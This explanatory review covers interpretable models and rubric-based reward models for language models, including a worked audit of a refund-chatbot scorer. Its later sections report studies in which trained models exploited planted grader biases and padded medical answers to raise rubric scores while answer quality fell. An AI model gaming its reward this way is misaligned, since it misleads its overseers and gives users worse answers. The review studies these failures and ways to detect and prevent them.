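In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, who developed the SLIM scorecards with Ustun, argues for building models that people can read from the start, rather than building an opaque model and explaining it with a second, simpler one that imitates it. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, and one that matches it 90% of the time gives a wrong explanation in one case out of ten.

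A model can closely imitate another model's scores while using different variables, so it can give a wrong explanation of those scores. COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate a program that does not.

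Rudin also argues that readable models don't have to be less accurate. Three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, nearly three quarters of 130-item forms will contain a mistake. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's proposal that nobody should use an opaque model for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable one is similarly accurate.

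But Rudin makes the accuracy claim mainly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age. A chatbot's reply is text, and a rubric-based scorer relies on the grader to turn it into such features. Rudin's argument therefore supports the weighted sum, but the grader that supplies its inputs is still opaque.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objects that people use "interpretable" for several properties. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand how the training procedure behaves, for instance whether it always reaches the same solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these properties.

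A weighted sum of ten verdicts can have all three of the properties Lipton uses to define transparency, which are simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. But Lipton argues that no type of model is interpretable in itself, since a linear model with enough inputs can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Decomposability also requires inputs that people can understand, and a person can check a grader's verdicts only against examples.

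A weight can mislead even when its name is clear. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. Different fitting methods gave conflicting results about whether the same data contained racial bias. A model may also be hard to understand even when every number is visible. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) studied a simulated grid small enough to show every reward in one chart. Rewards learned from preferences remained hard to read, even after the researchers converted them into simpler rewards that lead to the same best behaviour.

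### Whether people use transparent models better

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested transparency on 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some saw its weights and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for everyone on all but one apartment. The two-feature model was

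price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

People who saw these weights were much better at guessing what the model would predict. They didn't follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced at about $1.5 million, far too high. The table shows how seeing the weights affected people's ability to correct such mistakes.

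| Experiment | People | Set-up | Effect of seeing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Corrected less |
| 2 | 750 | Typical US prices | Corrected less |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimate before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Corrected less without the warning, no clear difference with it |

The published test statistics imply a modest effect, about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second and fourth. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted people from the unusual apartment. In the first two experiments, people did worst when they saw all eight weights, so a display of ten criteria and weights might not help someone checking replies one at a time.

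The researchers themselves saw from the weights that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, and used this to design apartments on which it would fail. Visible weights may therefore be more useful for finding likely failures than for judging individual cases.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) also reports mixed results. Participants edited texts to make a classifier less confident. Seeing a linear classifier's weights during practice helped them lower its confidence by over 13 extra points while practising and 3 in a later test. With a neural network, two standard explanation methods didn't help in the later test, but the weights of a linear model trained to imitate the network did. So an imitation can be useful even though, as Rudin argues, it isn't completely faithful.

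*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affected people's ability to tell which model was more accurate. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people's average error was 108.75 with a transparent model and 115.90 with an opaque one, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Allowing people to adjust the predictions had a larger effect. None of these experiments tested a rubric with a language model as grader.

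### Perceiving attributes and ranking them

Two graders may prefer different responses because they see different qualities in them, or because they care about different qualities. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, published in September, call these two steps perception and prioritization. They had 21 language models compare the responses in 50,013 pairs, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. They then fitted weights to each model's overall choices:

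P(grader prefers A) = sigmoid(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here d is the grader's own judgement of which response has more of an attribute, w is the attribute's weight, and b is a constant.

When two graders preferred different responses, they still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons. This figure excludes two graders that were strongly influenced by the order of the responses, and every comparison on which either grader changed its answer when the order changed. Agreement was much lower on some of the most important attributes, at 64.2% for factual accuracy and 66.0% for the correctness of the final answer, compared with 50% for random choices.

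The weights differed between graders, with an average correlation of 0.61, but were nearly the same when estimated from different halves of one grader's data. The weights predicted about 82% of the graders' choices. Cao and colleagues warn that the weights describe a grader's behaviour, not its internal computation. A grader may value an attribute more for some prompts than for others, or combine attributes in ways a sum can't express.

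A grader given a readable rubric can still be hard to inspect. When Cao and colleagues added six criteria to the prompts of four graders, the graders' choices agreed better with the reference labels but became harder to predict from their earlier attribute judgements. For Qwen3.5-4B, the share of choices predicted correctly fell from 77.1% to 74.2%. The rubric may have changed how the graders perceived the attributes, how they combined them, or both.

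A developer can avoid the problem by letting the weighted sum make the decision, so that its weights are the ones in use. Fitting the weights to the reference labels raised average accuracy from 66.5% to 72.0%. With 256 labels from each data source, this method beat fine-tuning on all four graders that Cao and colleagues compared. With only 32 per source, two of the four graders did slightly worse than with no adjustment. Fine-tuning did better on three of the four when it used all the training data, about 2,000 labels per source.

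### Other ways to inspect a reward model

ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, gives a response 19 scores with names such as honesty and safety. A second network, called the gate, reads the prompt x and decides how much each score counts:

R = g₁(x)·r₁′ + … + g₁₉(x)·r₁₉′, where rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ·r_verbosity

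The coefficients g are never negative and add up to 1. The correction λ removes each score's correlation with verbosity, as measured on one dataset. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the conventional network it was built on.

A reader can see how much safety counted for a particular prompt, but not why, because the gate has over six million weights. The coefficients also need careful interpretation. They are all positive or zero, but the correction can make verbosity count against a response, and some of the 19 scores overlap, such as two separate ones for helpfulness. *reward-lens* (2026) compared ArmoRM with a conventional Skywork model by finding the layer at which the score difference between two responses reached half its final size. In the Skywork model, this consistently happened about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, it happened earlier on average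 and varied much more from pair to pair, so having named scores didn't make the internal process more regular.

The version of Zhang and colleagues' sparse-autoencoder reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, at most 192 of which are active for any response. A developer can change one feature's weight without affecting the scores of responses where that feature is inactive. But each score is a sum of up to 192 terms, which is too long for most people to follow.

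Contrastive explanations test how a reward model's preferences change when responses are edited, without looking inside the model. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, had GPT-4o make the preferred response worse, or the other one better, on one of 15 attributes at a time. If the preference flips, the attribute probably mattered. They found edits to both responses that flipped the preference in 69% and 80% of comparisons on two datasets of short replies, but in only 33% on the longer replies of HelpSteer2. In one example, a refusal to discuss betting on dog fights received a higher reward when it was made more disrespectful.

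This method can only find preferences about attributes on its list. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead generates open-ended explanations from the differences between high- and low-scoring responses, then tests each one by adding and removing the feature it describes.

| Method | Data needed | What a reader can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric with fitted weights | Dozens to thousands of human labels | The criteria, the weights and, by example, the verdicts |
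| ArmoRM | About 585,000 rated examples and a million preference pairs, labelled partly by people and partly by language models | The 19 scores and their coefficients for each prompt |
| Sparse-autoencoder model | About 80,000 preference pairs, with no attribute labels | Which features were active and what each added |
| Contrastive explanations | No new labels | Whether a particular edit changes the preference |

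### When one overall rating did better

Splitting a judgement into attributes can make a model less accurate. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models using about 5,000 AI-generated images, each rated from 1 to 4 by nine people. One model predicted the average rating directly. Others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as distortion and brightness, then combined them in a weighted sum, like the concept bottleneck of Laguna and colleagues. The direct model predicted the ratings of new images more accurately.

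The attribute labels came from AI models rather than people, so they may have been wrong, or the list may have left out what people cared about. A second experiment removed both problems by using a fixed decision tree over three of the attributes to define a good image. Models trained on those three attributes beat the direct model. Adding more attributes hardly helped, and replacing the three with others made the results much worse. Attribute labels therefore helped when the researchers knew which attributes mattered, but developers usually don't know this.

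Collecting such labels from people would also have been slow. In a separate comparison of images, annotators spent 53 seconds on an overall choice and 186 seconds in total on eight attributes. They were unsure 98.6% of the time when judging whether one image was funnier.

### Auditing a ten-criterion scorer

Suppose a shop uses a ten-criterion scorer to rank its chatbot's replies about refunds. To audit it, someone who knows the refund policy labels 100 replies on every criterion before seeing the weights or the grader's verdicts. For each criterion, the sample includes at least 20 replies that meet it and 20 that don't. At 20 seconds per judgement, the labelling takes about five and a half hours. For each criterion, the auditor then calculates the grader's average verdict on the replies labelled as meeting it and on those labelled as not meeting it, and multiplies the difference by the criterion's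 written weight.

| Criterion | Written weight | Average verdict if not met | Average verdict if met | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 4 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 3.40 |
| Agrees with the refund policy | 4 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Gives the next step | 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.60 |
| States the deadline | 1 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Is polite | 1 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Apologises | 1 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
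| Uses plain words | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Uses the customer's name | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blames the customer | −3 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −2.10 |
| Promises extra compensation | −4 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −2.00 |

The model gives agreeing with the policy four times the weight of using the customer's name, but in practice the two count equally, because the grader gives almost the same policy score to replies that follow the policy and replies that contradict it.

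Errors in the grader's verdicts can reverse a ranking. Reply A is correct, polite and plainly worded, and it gives the next step, but it leaves out the deadline, the apology and the name. Reply B contradicts the policy but meets every other positive criterion. Neither reply blames the customer or promises extra compensation. If every verdict were right, A would score 12 points and B 11. With the grader's average verdicts, A scores 9.5 and B 11.4.

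The estimate is rough but enough to show the problem. If 20 of the 100 replies contradict the policy and verdicts within each group have a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% interval for the policy's effective weight is about 0.4 to 1.6, well below 4.

The auditor can confirm the cause with edits like those of Jiang and colleagues. Changing "30 days" to "90 days" in 20 correct replies should lower the policy verdict every time. Adding the customer's name to 20 others should change only the verdict on names. If adding the name also raises the politeness verdict, the name has even more influence than the table suggests.

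To look for missing criteria, the auditor shows people 50 new pairs of replies that the scorer ranks far apart and asks which reply they prefer in each, without showing them the scores. When people disagree with the scorer, the auditor reads both replies for a property missing from the list, and checks whether people consistently preferred the shorter reply.

The same grader should also give each of these replies a single overall rating. If those ratings match people's choices as often as the ten-criterion score does, the criteria haven't made the scorer more accurate on these pairs. However, the single rating would not have shown the auditor that the grader was misjudging the refund policy.

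## Training a language model to raise the score

The refund audit covers replies that a chatbot wrote before it was trained on the score. Suppose the grader passes any reply that contains the sentence "This follows our refund policy", even if the reply contradicts the policy. If only 4 of 200 labelled replies contain the sentence and 2 of those contradict the policy, the fault lowers the grader's accuracy by one percentage point. Training makes high-scoring replies more common, so the sentence might spread to 80% of them. If half of those contradict the policy, the grader would wrongly pass 40% of all replies. The original labels were correct, but the replies they cover are no longer typical of what the chatbot writes.

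### Cheap criteria

Training can also go wrong even when the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever. The rubric gives 5 points for saying clearly whether the baby needs urgent care and 1 point each for six easy items, such as mentioning fluids or rest.

| | Points | Chance before training | Chance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear decision on urgent care | 5 | 50% | 20% |
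| Each of six easy items | 1 | 30% | 100% |
| Average score out of 11 | | 4.3 | 7.0 |

The model learns to list every easy item, and the longer answer often makes the decision hard to find. It gains 4.2 points on the easy items and loses 1.5 on the decision, so the score rises. The decision would have to be worth more than 14 points for this change to lower the score. The easy items are also quicker to learn, because the model can already mention fluids, while the decision takes medical reasoning that it may lack.

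### A reward with planted faults

Researchers usually can't tell which of a grader's many biases a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting the biases themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B with

reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

Qwen3.5-27B gave the clean score by applying the rubric. The same model, with a separate prompt, set the bonus to 1 if a response had a planted feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, a friendly closing, praise for the response itself and a fixed layout. The researchers tried each feature on instruction-following tasks and medical questions.

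In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. The table shows the training step at which this began; each step adjusts the model once. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means it was equally common in both.

| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
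|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Medical | Friendly closing | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |

Within each task, the model found features sooner the more often they accompanied good answers. The chance of both tasks' orderings of three features matching by luck is only 1 in 36, but the pattern comes from just six runs.

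On HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by doctors, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained on the clean score alone scored 47.4. Adding the self-praise bonus lowered the result to 36.1. With bonuses for the other two features that the model exploited, it scored 43.2 and 44.4, which is still above the untrained model but loses most of the gain from training. A bonus this large for one simple feature is easier to find than most natural biases, and the clean score comes from a language model that has its own biases.

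### Higher scores, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows the fever problem in a real training run. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, using the total points as the reward, and then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each question. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that doctors had agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, and that the researchers kept out of training. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

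Answers became four times as long, but length alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness, since a version with answers 42% shorter scored 27.1. The KL penalty, the usual safeguard, restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both measures, and it agreed with individual doctors' labels almost as well as other doctors did (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced accuracy measure).

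The researchers could see the problem by editing the model's answers before training and scoring them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate the grader's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they used 300 test prompts to find the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit. They then measured the share of these, by weight, that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger one, it stayed between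 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

Using a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, didn't fix the rubric's flaws. After medical training with this grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. It rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% depended on being correct or leaving something out.

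Mahmoud and colleagues blame the missing criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the addition of points. Both explanations are probably right. Grouping the same criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and missing criteria could explain much of the rest.

### Answers written to beat a rubric

A rubric can be exploitable before anyone trains on it. Qin and colleagues had eleven language models write rubrics for 150 questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score highly. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored that answer and an honest one that admitted the gap in the evidence. A rubric failed if the designed answer made unsupported claims and still scored at least as high as the honest one.

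Between 8% and 26% of each model's rubrics failed. On the 45 hardest questions, 36% to 98% failed. The researchers chose these questions because at least two of three reference models failed on them, so the high rates are unsurprising. Rubrics based on a hidden list of permitted and forbidden claims never failed on the same 45 questions, which shows that a sufficiently informed rubric can resist this attack.

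One question asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the evidence included no prevention trials. Under a rubric written by Claude Sonnet, the absence of trials meant a probability of 0.0%, and that figure earned full marks. The answer designed to score well got 100 points, while the honest answer got 36.

Telling the models to reward faithful use of evidence reduced Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate on the hard questions from 67% to 49%. The reductions for two other models were smaller and could be due to chance. All of these rates depend on which model is used as the Oracle to flag unsupported claims. The attack also differs from training, where the model never reads the rubric but gets many thousands of attempts.

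### Dropping criteria at random

If the rubric changes at every step, no single trick pays every time. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) put this into practice as follows:

1. For each prompt, leave out a random share of the criteria, keeping at least three.
2. Score all 16 of the model's responses to that prompt on the remaining criteria.
3. Draw a new selection at the next training step.
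4. Use the full rubric for every evaluation.

All 16 responses must be scored on the same criteria because the algorithm rewards each one relative to the others. When a criterion is missing, a response that led only because of that criterion loses its lead, but one that is better on many criteria usually stays ahead.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria state the same requirement and each independently has a 50% chance of being left out, the requirement disappears only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and leaves out whole groups, so the requirement disappears 50% of the time. Block dropout also helps with double counting.

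GPT-4o-mini graded the training responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model on separate test questions every 20 steps. The table gives the averages of Claude's scores from steps 400 to 600.

| Model and subject | No dropout | Half the criteria dropped | Further gain from blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 28.2 | 30.1 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 50.4 | 57.4 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, medicine | 23.2 | 26.2 | +2.8 |
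| Qwen3-4B, science | 41.6 | 43.7 | +1.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 16.3 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 34.4 | 37.8 | +2.2 |

Most of these gains are small enough to be luck, though the seven-point gain in science is less likely to be. Yang and colleagues repeated the dropout runs only for the 4B model in medicine. The second run with ordinary dropout scored 23.1, no better than training without dropout. Block dropout's 2.8-point gain is measured against that run, but in the first pair of runs ordinary dropout beat block dropout by 1.1 points.

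Stopping training at the right time would have helped more than dropout. Without dropout, the 8B model peaked at 31.2 in medicine and 67.5 in science, both within about the first 250 steps, and then declined. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising in the medical run, so a developer who watched only that score would not have known when to stop.

### Paying for criteria together

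*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, a method that changes how responses earn points. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria in each checklist into two to five dimensions, such as ruling out an emergency or deciding where the patient should go. For each dimension, it writes a description and a failure clause, such as "the answer fails if it delays urgent care". A response earns the combined weight of a dimension's criteria only if it meets all of them and the failure clause doesn't apply.

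In the fever example, an answer with all six easy items but no decision gets 6 of 11 points if the points are simply added, and none if all seven criteria form one dimension. The drawback of large dimensions is that an answer with the right decision but only five easy items also gets none. With everything merged into one dimension, all the responses in about two thirds of the groups got the same reward, and a model learns nothing from such a group.

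| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 lost points and slightly increased coverage. It still left the model 17 points below where it started, because points from different dimensions add up and extra material keeps raising the total score. When no rubric was given, one judge usually preferred the ProRubric model to the untrained one, and another usually preferred the untrained one.

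The last row shows that the all-or-nothing rule isn't essential in medicine, where a grader that read the original checklist and gave one score from 1 to 10 did just as well. But in science, the overall score recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric.

### Fresh labels during training

A small labelled set can show when to stop training, if the labels are for the trained model's own responses. At intervals, the developer samples new responses to held-out prompts, mixes them with responses from an earlier version and has annotators label them all without knowing which is which. If the new responses score higher but annotators label them as worse, the developer goes back to the earlier version.

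Suppose people accept a share p₁ of the earlier responses and p₂ of the new ones. For an 80% chance of noticing the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of labels needed for each version is about

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Fall in acceptable responses | Labels per version |
|---|---|
| From 80% to 60% | 80 |
| From 80% to 70% | 290 |
| From 80% to 75% | 1,090 |

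Direct comparisons need fewer labels. If people prefer the earlier version's response on 70% of prompts, about 50 comparisons are usually enough to detect that preference, and at 60% it takes about 200. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the panel preferred the untrained model 78% of the time. If people had shared that preference, about 25 comparisons would have been enough to detect it.

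A preference doesn't show what went wrong, so the developer can have people check the criteria that the grader has recently begun to credit. With about 55 verdicts at each check, the developer could detect a rise in the share of wrong credits from 39% to 65%. Reading responses also helps, since reading 30 gives a 96% chance of seeing a habit that occurs in one response in ten.

Wang and colleagues recommend looking for a suspicious habit in late, high-scoring responses, counting how often it appears at a few widely spaced points in training, and then closely examining the period when it spreads. Five of the researchers labelled 120 responses for the planted features without knowing which training step each response came from, and their agreement was high (alpha 0.90). However, they knew which feature to look for, which a developer usually won't know.

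The first check should come early. In a repeat of the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. But frequent checks make a false alarm more likely. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so a developer should confirm a bad result on a second sample before abandoning a run.

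### Whether readable criteria help

Readable criteria make exploitation easier to diagnose. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the reason for the mistake. In 36% of cases the response met only part of a criterion with several requirements, in 35% the grader credited something the response never stated, and in 29% the grader accepted a loosely related point. A developer can address the first kind of mistake by splitting the criterion into separate requirements, whereas conventional reward models offer no repair as obvious as this.

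Developers can also close a loophole in advance. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents on a safety rubric. They subtracted 0.6 from the reward when an agent's written reasoning was empty, because they expected that agents might skip it to avoid breaking a rule. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in generated rubrics before training starts.

The argument against readable criteria is that scoring each item separately lets a model learn which items are easiest to satisfy. The best evidence is the medical comparison, where the same checklist led to an appropriateness score of 26.0 when each item earned its own points and 36.7 when the grader gave one overall score. Yang and colleagues add that generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur across many prompts, so a model can use one template to earn points on all of them.

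None of these experiments compares a rubric with a conventional reward model trained for the same task. *RUBAS* comes closest, because it also tried an opaque safety classifier as the reward. With the classifier, one of three models stopped making usable tool calls, while the rubric slightly improved that model's tool use. But the rubric also rewarded helpfulness and the classifier didn't, which may explain the result without the rubric's readability playing any part. Optimising a learned score doesn't always do harm, as AutoMetrics showed in its small airline-agent test.

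The medical result suggests keeping the criteria readable but paying for them together, although a single overall score gives up the visible weights.
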